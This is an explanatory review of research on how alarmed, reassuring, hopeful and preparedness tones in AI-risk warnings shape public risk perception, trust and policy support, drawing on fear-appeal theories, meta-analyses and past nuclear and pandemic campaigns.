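# How the Tone of AI Risk Messages Affects Public Attitudes

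## What the tone of a warning is and how its effects are measured

The tone of a message is its emotional manner, which may be alarmed, reassuring, hopeful or matter-of-fact. People who speak publicly about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) use all of these tones, and they disagree about which serves the public best. Psychologists, political scientists and communication researchers study this question by showing people different messages and comparing what those people then think of AI, whom they trust and which laws they want.

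Some speakers want the public to be afraid. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, the historian Rutger Bregman (2026) argued that the forecasters with the most frightening predictions have had the better record for ten years. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, accused AI firms of "gambling with our lives". Others call such talk fearmongering and suspect a motive. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was using fear to shape the industry's rules to its own advantage. *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) pointed out that a warning of extinction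 also advertises how powerful the product is. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) objected that talk of the end of the world makes matters worse when AI is already doing harm.

A third camp asks for calm preparation. In an essay excerpted in Welborn's *How to Worry About AI* (2026), the policy writer Oren Cass complained that the fight between "catastrophism and complacency" leaves too little room for pragmatism, as he thinks it did with climate change. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei rejected both the dismissive attitude of "Nothing to worry about here!" and "doomerism", by which he mostly means thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way.

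Readers can disagree about these labels, and the same message can seem sober to one and alarmist to another. Sacks accused the company Amodei runs of fearmongering, and Amodei himself says he wrote his essay to "jolt people awake". Researchers therefore have to ask readers how a message struck them rather than decide its tone themselves.

### A sample message

The best-known warning of this kind is a 22-word sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. The sentence urges the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but Meta's leaders did not.

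The Center kept the statement short deliberately. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), it explained that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement might "open up discussion". The announcement on the web forum LessWrong, *Statement on AI Extinction*, described the same hope in terms of the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can voice without losing their standing. The declared aim was to make the subject respectable. Measuring only how much fear the statement caused would therefore capture an effect that its publishers had not said they wanted.

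The sentence also shows that a message has content, a source and a frame as well as a tone. It has little factual content, with no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen. Much of its force comes from its source, the people who signed it. Its frame, meaning the aspect of the subject it emphasizes, is human extinction, whereas other messages about AI emphasize lost jobs or medical benefits. Its tone is rather flat and formal, although the word "extinction" is frightening in any tone.

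The text around the sentence has a different tone. The sentence makes a claim about priorities, but the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) makes one about size, putting the risk of extinction "on Scale with Nuclear War". The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, then calls for guardrails and institutions "so that AI risks don't catch us off guard". This is a preparedness message, which treats a danger as possible and tells people or governments how to be ready for it. Hendrycks also makes a hope appeal, which names a threat but stresses that people can reduce it, when he recalls that the world has cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war. People who remember "the extinction warning" of 2023 may have any of these messages in mind.

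### Separating tone from frame, source and content

Communication scholars have studied frames the longest. Robert Entman wrote in 1993 that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality" and make them stand out, to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, who is to blame or what to do (quoted in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*). De Vreese and Lecheler, in *Framing Theory*, distinguish emphasis frames, which stress different considerations, from equivalency frames, which put the same content in different words. "A 90% chance of survival" and "a 10% chance of death" are equivalency frames for the same surgery. Politicians use emphasis frames when one discusses AI as a matter of jobs and another as a matter of national security, and their listeners receive different information.

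Tone is closer to the surgeon's case, because in principle a writer can change it without changing any facts. In practice this is difficult. Suppose engineers at a national laboratory estimate a 1 in 10 chance that, within ten years, attackers using AI will black out a large city for three days.

| Tone | Message |
|---|---|
| Alarmed | Three days without light or heat, and hospitals counting their last hours of fuel. Engineers at the national laboratory put the chance that attackers using AI will do this to a large city within ten years at a terrifying 1 in 10. |
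| Reassuring | Engineers at the national laboratory see only a 1 in 10 chance that attackers using AI will black out a large city for three days in the next ten years. The grid is in good hands, and nobody need lose sleep. |
| Preparedness | Engineers at the national laboratory put the chance that attackers using AI will black out a large city for three days within ten years at 1 in 10. That is high enough to plan for. Grid operators can practise restarting by hand, and households can store water. |

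The versions share the same source, event, odds and period, but they differ in some of their content as well as in their adjectives and mood. Only the alarmed version mentions hospitals, and only the reassuring one offers assurance about the grid. The preparedness version adds two things readers can do, which gives them a sense of efficacy, the belief that a response would work and that they can carry it out. If readers of that version supported new safety rules more than readers of the alarmed one did, the cause could be either the calm tone or the advice. To find out which, a researcher would compare four versions, alarmed and calm, each with and without the advice.

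The source of a warning needs the same care. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature* is a review for organisations that work on existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future). It gives the example of a group that warns about lung cancer but is funded by a tobacco company. People will doubt the group's warning even if every word is correct. The review also recommends a tone that fits the seriousness of the danger. That advice is sensible for radon or floods but harder to follow for AI, because people disagree about how serious the danger is.

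### Five outcomes

Researchers measure five kinds of effect. Risk perception is how likely and how serious a person judges a danger to be. Emotion covers fear, worry, anger and hope. Trust may be in the speaker, or in scientists, companies and governments in general. Policy support is agreement with a measure such as compulsory safety tests. Action means signing a petition, giving money or writing to a legislator, though many surveys record only whether people say they would.

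A message can change one measure of attitudes and leave another unchanged, sometimes because the second was already near its maximum. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers a talk and discussion at Harvard University about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The audience's median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, because nearly everyone already agreed before the talk.

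A warning may persuade people who lack the means to act on it. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature* notes that even a persuasive vaccination campaign does not change the behaviour of people who cannot afford the vaccine. An emotional appeal without practical steps can also end in panic or apathy. This is why efficacy is central to theories of the fear appeal, a message that describes a threat and arouses fear of it. Policy support depends on other beliefs as well, since a reader may be convinced that AI is dangerous but also that the government would regulate it badly. Trust can fall while risk perception rises if readers accept that the danger exists but feel that the speaker is trying to frighten them.

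### How an experiment isolates a message

In a survey experiment, a computer randomly assigns each respondent a message. Random assignment matters because people who choose to read alarming articles differ from people who avoid them. If the groups are large, it makes them about equal in age, politics, prior worry and everything else, including traits that nobody thought to measure. Any later difference between the groups then comes from the message or from chance, and researchers can estimate how large a difference chance alone is likely to produce.

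One of the groups is the control group, whose members read nothing or a neutral text. If they read nothing, comparing them with people who read an alarmed message measures the effect of reading about the danger at all. To measure the effect of tone, researchers have to compare the alarmed message with a calmer text that contains the same facts.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) came close to this ideal in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, although they studied human-like descriptions of AI rather than tone. They edited published articles about recommendation systems and large language models, the technology behind chatbots, into two versions with the same substance. One version described AI in human terms ("how they think") and the other did not ("the mechanisms behind them"). Four groups each read about one topic in one version, and a fifth read a "Doomsday"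 packet of excerpts from articles on catastrophic risks. The 900 participants, all US residents, answered questions about AI before and after reading.

Human or non-human wording made no substantial difference to readers' views. The Doomsday packet did shift them, which makes the null result more credible because it shows that one reading session can change answers to these questions. The shift does not show that the alarming tone was the cause, because the Doomsday articles also differed from the other texts in facts and frame, and no group read a calm version of the same warnings.

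Another, smaller problem is that Hou and colleagues excluded everyone who scored below 7 out of 9 on a reading test, which removed 38 of 200 people from one group and 3 of 100 from the Doomsday group. Because they did this after the reading, the remaining people may differ systematically between groups.

A reading test shows whether people took in the text. Researchers also need a manipulation check to find out whether readers noticed the feature that was varied. In a study of tone, this check compares how alarming readers of the alarmed and calm versions found the text, or how afraid they felt. Without it, a null result could mean either that tone does not matter or that the two versions sounded alike.

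Preregistration guards against selective reporting. Before collecting data, researchers file a dated plan that names their hypotheses, outcomes and analyses. Without one, they could measure a dozen outcomes, report only the two that showed an effect, and sincerely misremember those two as the ones they had meant to study.

### Reading the numbers

Suppose that people rate their support for compulsory safety tests from 1 to 5. The control group averages 3.00, and the group that read an alarmed message averages 3.25. Whether a quarter of a point is a lot depends on how much people differ anyway. Statisticians express this as the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of an answer from the average. If it is 1, then

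effect size = (3.25 − 3.00) / 1 = 0.25.

Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.25 means that about 60% of the message group lies above the control group's mean, compared with 50% of the control group. A randomly chosen person who read the message will be more supportive than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 57% of the time. These percentages are approximate because answers on a five-point scale only roughly follow a bell curve. An effect of this size could change the result of a close referendum, though nobody would notice it in a conversation.

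The estimate becomes more precise as the number of respondents grows. With 500 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true effect, runs from about 0.13 to 0.37. With 50 in each group, it runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.6, so the researcher cannot tell whether the message raised or lowered support.

Researchers often use mediation analysis to study why a message worked. The method divides the message's effect into parts. Suppose the alarmed message raised support for regulation by 0.25 points and worry by 0.5 points, and among people who read the same message, each extra point of worry goes with 0.3 points more support. Worry would then account for 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 points of the increase in support, and something else would account for the other 0.10. This causal claim is fragile because people were randomly assigned a message, but not a level of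 worry. People who worry easily may favour regulation for other reasons, in which case the 0.15 is too high.

Many studies also run a large number of tests. Testing four messages on five outcomes, for example, takes 20. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if data at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time when the message has no effect. Across 20 independent tests of messages that have no effect, this threshold produces one false positive on average and a 64% chance of at least one. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 5% to 0.25%. This makes small real effects easier to miss, and the effects of tone may well be small.

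### What each kind of study can show

A randomised experiment gives the best evidence that a message caused a change. But most experiments measure the change minutes after a single reading, among people paid to read attentively. Hou and colleagues leave open whether wording matters more when people see it repeatedly.

Before-and-after studies can track people's views through a richer experience, such as a whole evening of argument, but they usually lack a control group. The Harvard figures come from 89 people who chose to attend and completed both surveys. The rise in their estimates combines the effects of the speakers' tone, their arguments, the mood of the room and perhaps a wish to give the expected answer.

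Campaign message tests are usually experiments with a narrower purpose, which is to find the draft that works best with a particular audience. An advocacy organization shows rival messages to randomly assigned groups and ranks the messages by the support they win. The organization can seldom tell from the ranking why one message did better, since the drafts tend to differ in frame, source and facts as well as in tone.

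Opinion polls measure what a population thinks at a given time, and repeated polls measure how that changes. Researchers cannot attribute a change to any one message from polls alone. When the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement in 2023, it cited an earlier poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. If a poll a month later had found 70%, the signatories could not have attributed the increase to their statement, because people had also spent that month reading other news about AI and using AI products.

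## Theories of why fear persuades or fails

Polls and experiments can show that a warning changed people's minds without showing why it did, or why a similar warning had no effect. Psychologists have worked on that question since the 1950s, mostly by studying campaigns about smoking, tooth decay, AIDS and other health risks. Their theories differ on how frightening a warning should be.

The earliest theories treated fear as a drive, an unpleasant tension that people act to get rid of. Irving Janis and his colleagues expected moderate fear to persuade best, because a mild warning would give people too little reason to act and a terrifying one would make them look away. A graph of persuasion against fear would then form an upside-down U. *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur* (Allen and Witte, 2004) reports that researchers dropped this theory in the 1970s because the curve did not appear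 in their data.

### Protection motivation theory

The psychologist Ronald Rogers replaced the fear drive with beliefs. In his protection motivation theory, published in 1975 and revised in 1983, a person who receives a warning makes two appraisals. The threat appraisal covers severity (how bad the harm would be) and vulnerability (how likely it is to happen to oneself). The coping appraisal covers response efficacy (whether the protective action works) and self-efficacy (whether one can carry it out). A sunbather will want to protect herself if she thinks that skin cancer is deadly, that she burns easily, that sunscreen works and that she can remember to put it on. Fear itself plays only a small part, through its link with how severe the danger seems.

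Rogers also thought that threat and efficacy interact, so that each matters more when the other is high. If persuasion depended on threat multiplied by efficacy, a frightening message would have no effect on readers who saw no remedy, whereas it would still persuade them somewhat if the two were added. A message can't backfire under either formula, and Allen and Witte object that the theory explains when fear appeals succeed but not how they fail.

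### The extended parallel process model

The communication researcher Kim Witte introduced the extended parallel process model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). She built on Howard Leventhal's idea that frightened people can try to control the danger or their own fear.

According to *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995), people first appraise the threat a message describes. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they ignore the message. If it seems serious and likely, they become afraid and consider what they can do about it. Those who believe they can avert the danger try to do so, which Witte calls danger control. Those who believe that nothing will help turn to fear control, in which they deny the danger, avoid thinking about it or decide that the speaker is manipulating them. Perceived threat determines how strongly people respond, and perceived efficacy determines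 whether they act or become defensive.

Suppose the danger is that terrorists use AI to design a virus, and the remedy is a law that makes sellers of synthetic DNA check their customers. These invented messages combine high and low threat with high and low efficacy.

| Threat | Efficacy | Message | Response that Witte's model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Within a few years terrorists could use AI to design a lethal virus, and no town would escape it. They would still have to buy DNA, and a law that makes sellers check every customer would stop most of them. Parliament votes in May, and letters from voters have swung two similar votes. | Danger control. The reader backs the law and may write a letter. |
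| High | Low | Within a few years terrorists could use AI to design a lethal virus, and no town would escape it. Nobody knows how to prevent this, and no government is strong enough to try. | Fear control. The reader decides that the experts are exaggerating, or stops following news about AI. |
| Low | High | Terrorists can learn little from AI that they could not find in a library. A law that makes sellers of DNA check their customers would deal with what danger there is, and a letter to your representative takes five minutes. | Little or none. Acting would be easy, but there seems to be no need. |
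| Low | Low | Terrorists can learn little from AI that they could not find in a library. If that ever changed, no law would make much difference. | Little or none. |

Many real warnings contain nothing about efficacy. Witte expects readers of such warnings to rely on past experience and existing beliefs. The one-sentence extinction statement of 2023, for example, calls for making the risk a priority but names no measure. By her account, it should persuade people who trust governments to control technology and put off people who do not.

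Witte calls the level at which perceived threat overtakes perceived efficacy the critical point. Readers who are moderately confident become more willing to act as a warning grows more frightening, until the danger seems insurmountable and they give up. Very confident readers never reach that point. To find out which side of it an audience is on, Witte proposed a formula:

discriminating value = standardised efficacy score − standardised threat score

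A positive value should mean danger control and a negative one fear control. In a pilot study, 40 students read a message about preventing AIDS and answered questions about it. Those with positive values had more favourable attitudes to condoms than those with negative values, but the difference between the two groups' intentions to use condoms could easily have been due to chance. Witte presented these results as preliminary.

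The formula also has a weakness because it uses standardised scores, which measure how far each person is from the sample average. Roughly half of any audience will therefore score negative, whether the audience as a whole is confident or in despair. In the pilot study, the groups had 20 and 19 members. The formula can rank readers by how likely they are to become defensive, but it cannot identify the point at which a warning starts to fail.

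### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis averages the effect sizes of many experiments, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. The four reviews most relevant to these theories are Witte and Allen (2000), *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*; Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), *Threatening communication*; Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), *Appealing to Fear*; and Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*. The effects in the table are in standard deviations. Those for Witte and Allen are converted from the correlations in the 2004 French abridgement.

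| Review | Evidence | Effect of strong fear appeals | Role of efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witte and Allen | More than 100 articles | 0.28 on attitudes, 0.22 on intentions, 0.30 on behaviour | Higher efficacy persuades more, but without a significant interaction with threat |
| Peters, Ruiter and Kok | 6 experiments | 0.31 on behaviour when efficacy is high | Threat has no significant effect when efficacy is low |
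| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples, 27,372 people | 0.29 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour together | 0.43 with an efficacy statement, 0.21 without |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | 158 comparisons, 19,736 people | 0.31 on intentions and behaviour together | 0.35 when the message says that the response works, 0.18 when it does not mention this |

These average effects are modest, and they do not isolate tone. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared the most frightening message in each experiment with no message if possible, otherwise with a neutral message, and with a milder warning only if neither was available. Much of their 0.29 average effect may therefore come from learning about the danger. The closest they came to testing tone was an analysis of 21 samples in which researchers had tried at least three levels of fear. Highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening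 ones (difference −0.05, confidence interval −0.34 to 0.24). Fear beyond a moderate level seems to add nothing on average, but the interval is so wide that a real benefit or harm is still possible.

Tannenbaum and colleagues found no condition in which fear appeals clearly backfired, but some people may still have resisted them. Allen and Witte report that stronger fear appeals also produced more defensive reactions. The correlation was 0.20, larger than the correlations with attitudes, intentions or behaviour. People who reacted defensively were less likely to accept the advice. An alarming message can therefore persuade some readers and make others more resistant, and an average effect shows only the net result.

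In Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, appeals for a single act, such as getting vaccinated, had an effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for appeals for habits such as exercise. Messages that stressed both how bad the harm is and how likely it is to affect the reader had an effect of 0.39, compared with 0.23 for messages that stressed severity alone. These comparisons are between experiments that differed in many other ways, so they are weaker evidence than comparisons within a randomized experiment.

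### Why the reviewers disagree

The main dispute is over whether fear persuades people who see no remedy. On the blog Sciencer (2016), a co-author of the 2013 review argued that earlier reviewers had selected studies too loosely, and that only experiments that vary both the threat and people's confidence that they can deal with it (efficacy) can settle the question. The 2013 review accepted only experiments that crossed high and low threat with high and low efficacy and then measured behaviour, which left six. In these, the effect of efficacy also depended on threat. It was 0.71 when threat was high and not significant when threat was low.

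This is the right design for the question, but six experiments are few. Witte and Allen had looked for the same interaction and not found it. In their data, high threat with low efficacy persuaded people more than low threat with low efficacy, which the extended parallel process model does not predict. They suggested they may have had too few studies to detect the interaction. Even so, they advised health campaigners that strong fear appeals work only with equally strong efficacy messages, which goes further than their results.

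Part of the disagreement comes from treating a missing efficacy statement as if it meant that readers doubt any remedy would work. Most people who read a leaflet about tetanus already know there is a vaccine, and most smokers know that quitting helps. The effect of 0.21 that Tannenbaum and colleagues found without efficacy statements may come largely from readers who already knew of a remedy. If so, fear does need a belief in some remedy to persuade, but the message does not always have to provide that belief.

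Bigsby and Albarracín separated messages that left out the remedy from messages that cast doubt on it. Fear appeals that cast doubt on the remedy still had an effect of 0.23. This is evidence against the strict claim that threat is useless without efficacy, although the estimate comes from 17 comparisons and covers intentions as well as behaviour.

Reviewers also disagree about which kind of efficacy matters. Ruiter, Kessels and colleagues (2014) summarised six meta-analyses in *Sixty years of fear appeal research* and concluded that advice on coping matters more than threat, especially advice that builds self-efficacy. By contrast, Bigsby and Albarracín found that fear appeals were more effective when they told people that the response works, but found no detectable benefit from telling people that they could manage it. However, their estimate for self-efficacy is imprecise, and only one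 experiment in their set varied the two kinds of efficacy independently. Their results therefore support telling people that a remedy works, but do not rule out that telling them they can manage it helps too.

Researchers also disagree about whether the frightening pictures on cigarette packs work. Kok, Peters and colleagues (2017) wrote that the reasoning behind fear appeals is "only true under specific, rare circumstances" and argued that the pictures do not work. Brewer, Hall and Noar (2018), in *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings increase quitting*, replied that newer studies show the pictures reduce smoking. Even if Brewer and colleagues are right, the result may not apply to dangers for which readers have no obvious remedy.

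A message can also frighten people without persuading them much. Carey, McDermott and Sarma (2013) found in *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* that threatening messages raised fear a great deal across 13 driving experiments, with a correlation of 0.64. But in the 27 samples on driving safety that Tannenbaum and colleagues combined, the estimated persuasive effect was only 0.11, and the true effect could be zero. Campaigners who measure only whether an advertisement frightened viewers may badly overestimate how much it persuaded them.

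### Reminders of death, pressure and numbness

Terror management theory explains differently why fear can fail to persuade. Its founders hold that people cling to their self-esteem and their view of the world to cope with knowing they will die. When reminded of death, they first push the thought away, and later hold on more firmly to whatever makes them feel valuable. So a warning that tanning kills could make people more attached to tanning if they tan to look attractive.

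Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions of terror management theory and found support for none. When a warning attacked something that people were proud of, the estimates did lean in the predicted direction, with an effect of −0.11 for messages that used the word "death" and 0.48 for those that did not. But the 0.48 comes from only six samples, and the confidence intervals overlap. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), Klein and colleagues repeated a classic version of the theory's basic experiment at 21 laboratories and found that thinking about death did not make Americans more defensive of their country. The theory is therefore a weak basis for avoiding the word "extinction" in messages about AI risk.

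Psychological reactance is resistance to pressure. Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people who sense a threat to their freedom to choose will try to reassert it, for example by rejecting the advice or disliking the adviser. Witte treats reactance as a form of fear control, but Brehm attributes it to pressure, which a calm message can also exert. To reduce reactance, Witte would have the message offer a workable response to the danger, while a follower of Brehm would remove the "must" and "have to".

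Reactance has better support than terror management. In a 2013 meta-analysis of 20 studies, Stephen Rains found that reactance consistently combines anger with counter-arguments. It may matter most for AI messages that ask readers to give something up, such as a demand that they stop using chatbots. A demand for safety tests may provoke less reactance because it mainly limits companies.

Emotional numbing means that people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the size of a danger, or fade as people hear about it repeatedly. In this theory, a warning about eight billion deaths is hardly more moving than one about a million, and the tenth such warning is less moving than the first. This would explain why adding fear eventually stops making messages more persuasive, but the same thing would happen if readers had nothing more to learn.

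Evidence on repetition is thin. Three of the studies in Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection compared one exposure with several, and in all three the fear appeal did worse after repetition. In one, the effect fell from 0.22 after one exposure to 0.06 after two and −0.10 after three, but each figure rests on 30 people or fewer, so chance could have produced the decline. Research on numbness to large numbers has also had setbacks. In 2023 Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated a well-known experiment in which people gave more to one identified victim than to a cause described with statistics, and did not find the effect. Numbness is the least tested of these explanations for fear appeals, because none of the 16 hypotheses that Tannenbaum and colleagues tested concerned it.

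### Dread and unfamiliarity

Paul Slovic and his colleagues studied the hazard rather than the message, asking why the public fears some technologies far more than experts do. In work that Slovic summarised in 1987, they had people rate many hazards on qualities such as how new, voluntary or controllable they were. Two factors, dread and the unknown, accounted for most of the differences in the ratings. Dread combines a feeling of horror with lack of control, the potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair division of risks and benefits. The unknown factor covers hazards that are new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to show their harm.

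Nuclear reactor accidents and DNA technology scored high on both factors, while bicycles and home swimming pools scored low on both. People judged dreaded hazards in particular to be riskier and wanted them regulated more strictly. A one-in-a-million risk may therefore seem acceptable to an expert and still alarm the public. These are correlations between ratings, so they do not prove that making a hazard sound more dreadful will raise its perceived risk.

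Advanced AI seems to belong with the dreaded and unknown risks, at least in scenarios where people lose control of it. A chatbot used for writing emails is familiar and seems harmless. How readers react to a message may depend largely on which of these they think of when they read "AI", and a writer can influence that without changing the tone.

Witte suggested that dread roughly corresponds to high perceived threat and that unknown hazards roughly correspond to low perceived efficacy. People do not know how to protect themselves from a hazard they do not understand. She admitted the fit is imperfect. For example, lack of control belongs to Slovic's dread factor, although it resembles low efficacy.

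Her example of reassurance that did not address the public's concerns comes from 1986, when European authorities responded to the Chernobyl accident by stressing the safety of their own reactors. In a poll near two French nuclear sites, only 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect the public if one happened, and 43% wanted to know about prevention and the effects of radioactivity. The authorities had tried to lower the perceived threat when people were asking about efficacy. The poll did not measure how people would have reacted to the information they wanted.

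A calm message with good advice can fail because people don't see why they need the advice. In 1988, American health officials advised 80 million households to test for radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into homes and causes lung cancer. Testing was cheap and simple, but few people responded, and Witte attributes this to low perceived threat. People who believed their own house was in real danger were more willing to test.

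### From personal health to AI policy

Four fifths of the comparisons in Bigsby and Albarracín concern health, where people can usually protect themselves, for example by getting vaccinated against tetanus. But if people fear that companies will lose control of advanced AI, any effective response would have to be collective or political.

Efficacy then involves more beliefs than in the health studies. The reader has to believe that a measure such as compulsory safety testing would reduce the danger, that citizens can together get a government to adopt it, and that their own vote or letter is worth the effort. In the extended parallel process model, response efficacy and self-efficacy add up, but a law has to both pass and work to help, so the chances of each must be multiplied. Suppose a reader thinks that a testing law has an 80% chance of working if it passes and a 10% chance of passing.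 The chance that it helps is 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. Persuading this reader that the law is 90% likely to work raises the figure to 9%, while persuading them that it is 20% likely to pass raises it to 16%. Readers may not reason this way, but if they do, campaigners should spend less effort on the merits of a law and more on showing that it can pass.

The evidence closest to AI policy suggests smaller effects than the overall averages. Bigsby and Albarracín found an effect of only 0.06 for environmental topics, compared with 0.55 for cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues, who also counted attitudes, found 0.24 for environmental and social topics. Their average effect was 0.14 for samples from the general population and 0.34 for university students. The intervals around those last two figures overlap slightly, but the effect of an AI warning on the public would probably be smaller than 0.3.

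Whether a warning succeeds also depends on its political aim. Witte describes angry protests by people who live next to a nuclear reactor as reactance, and so as fear control. But a campaigner who is trying to change the law may want people to protest. Researchers who apply Witte's model to AI therefore cannot assume that anger at companies means a warning has failed. They would have to find out whether the anger leads people to take part in politics or to dismiss the danger.

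Agreeing with a policy in a survey is also much easier than giving up cigarettes. A frightened person may tick "strongly support" for a testing law without believing it will pass, because it is the only remedy offered. Fear without efficacy could therefore raise support for a policy without changing what people do. *From Emotion to Expression* (Shankaran, Lapesa and Wagner, 2026) describes a related idea from political science called securitization. Leaders present an issue as a threat to a group's existence, and if the public accepts this, emergency measures come to seem justified. Fear can change what people will let a government do even if they have no confidence in their own ability to act.

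### Predictions for messages about AI

These theories were not developed with AI in mind, so the predictions below extend them. The predictions assume that the alarmed message offers no remedy, the hopeful one names the danger and a workable policy, and the reassuring one plays down the danger.

| Theory | Alarmed message | Hopeful message | Reassuring message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection motivation | Support for action rises among readers who already believe in a remedy | Largest rise in support | Support falls because the threat seems smaller |
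| Extended parallel process | Confident readers act, and helpless ones deny or avoid the danger | Most action, provided the danger still seems serious | Unworried readers lose interest, and frightened ones stay defensive if they learn of no remedy |
| Terror management | Talk of extinction makes readers defend their existing views of technology and politics | A weaker defence if the message avoids death | Little or no defence |
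| Reactance | Resistance if the message is pushy | Less resistance if it leaves readers a choice | Resistance if it tells worried people how to feel |
| Emotional numbing | Impact fades with repetition and hardly grows with the number of deaths | Less fading if it relies less on shock | No clear prediction |
| Dread and unfamiliarity | Perceived risk rises if AI seems new and uncontrollable | Perceived risk falls if AI seems controllable | Perceived risk falls if AI seems familiar and under control |

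Witte's model and Slovic's findings suggest different effects for hopeful messages about AI. In Witte's model, hope works by raising efficacy while the threat stays high. Slovic's findings suggest that control reduces dread, so the same message may make AI seem less risky and weaken the case for a law. Researchers who compare fearful with hopeful articles about AI therefore need to measure perceived risk and efficacy as well as policy support. If they measure only policy support, a hopeful article that raises efficacy and lowers perceived risk by similar amounts could appear to have no effect.

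## Preparedness messages about pandemics, disasters, nuclear war and climate change

People have warned the public about nuclear war, epidemics and climate change for much longer than about AI. Many who did so professionally now advise saying plainly that the danger is real, then telling people what to do about it. This agrees with Witte's extended parallel process model, in which frightened people act only if they believe something will help. But most of the advice comes from experience, and experiments have not always supported the experts' intuitions.

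### What a preparedness message contains

A complete preparedness message states honestly that the danger is real and how uncertain it is, recommends specific actions, and names the people who should take them. The earlier blackout example did all of this. Without its advice to grid operators and households, it would have been only a warning, and readers would have had to guess whether anything could help. If it had only reassured readers that the grid is well managed, they would have seen no reason to prepare. Naming who should act matters because "we need to be ready" doesn't make anyone in particular responsible.

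Honesty about uncertainty is difficult when the event has never happened. Peter Sandman, who has advised companies and other clients on risk communication for more than 40 years, gives an example in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016). A group called the Global Priorities Project had written that human extinction was over five times likelier than a car crash to kill the average person, and *The Atlantic* based an article on the comparison. The comparison used a 0.1% annual chance of human extinction, which the Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, had assumed for a calculation but never offered as an estimate. The group published a correction. Sandman thinks that nobody can calculate the odds of extinction but that most people sense they are not trivial, and a preparedness message could say the same.

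### What experts told Johns Hopkins

In 2017 and 2018, a team at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security studied how to talk about global catastrophic biological risks, meaning biological events that could harm the whole human species or change the course of civilisation (Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues, 2019, *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases*). The team first interviewed 44 experts from 11 countries by phone, including biologists, historians of plague, public health specialists and researchers on existential risk. It then interviewed 20 people who had helped to put an earlier danger on the public agenda, seven of them for nuclear winter, seven for bioterrorism and six for climate change.

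Much of the advice was about avoiding hopelessness. One interviewee said that policymakers who face an unlikely catastrophe will put it in the "way-too-hard category" and work on something else. Another recommended offering solutions, even bad ones, to start a discussion. The most frequent suggestion was to point out that preparing for a rare catastrophe also has benefits in ordinary years. Better health systems, for example, help with cholera and malaria as well as with pandemics. Interviewees thought this argument essential in poorer countries, where catastrophic risk can look like a "boutique interest of the developed world".

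The team also advised campaigners to say "pandemic" instead of the technical term, which several interviewees found too apocalyptic. It recommended making the danger concrete and personal, as bioterrorism experts did when they described an attack on a politician's own district. It warned against using the most extreme scenarios to shock people, because such scenarios can make people fatalistic. It advised campaigners to include less extreme scenarios and present the risk as "grave yet tractable".

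Nuclear winter, one of the team's own cases, partly contradicts that last piece of advice. In 1983 Carl Sagan and four other scientists calculated that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could cool the Earth by 15°C or more. Sagan, already famous from television, told the public in *Parade* magazine two months before the paper appeared in *Science*. Some scientists complained that he had picked the most extreme models, and others argued that the result would be a milder "nuclear autumn". Yet the warning was discussed nationally, and in 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev told Ronald Reagan that nuclear winter had influenced his policy on nuclear weapons. An extreme scenario may not make people fatalistic if it has an obvious remedy, in this case disarmament.

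The interviewees disagreed about whether the planetary scale of nuclear winter had helped. One remembered that delegates at the United Nations in 1989 were chilled to learn that a war between the superpowers could harm even countries far from any target. Another, from the medical and humanitarian community, thought the public had reacted more strongly to the idea of firestorms in Boston or New York than to that of a later famine, and that a frozen planet was "gilding the lily" for people who had already heard a great deal about nuclear war.

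One interviewee objected to treating catastrophic risks as solvable in the same way as familiar ones, because then "they won't get funded, and people won't take them seriously". The team did not test this objection, or any of its advice, on an audience. For its historical cases, it chose people who had succeeded in drawing attention to a danger, so it heard less from campaigners who may have followed the same rules and failed.

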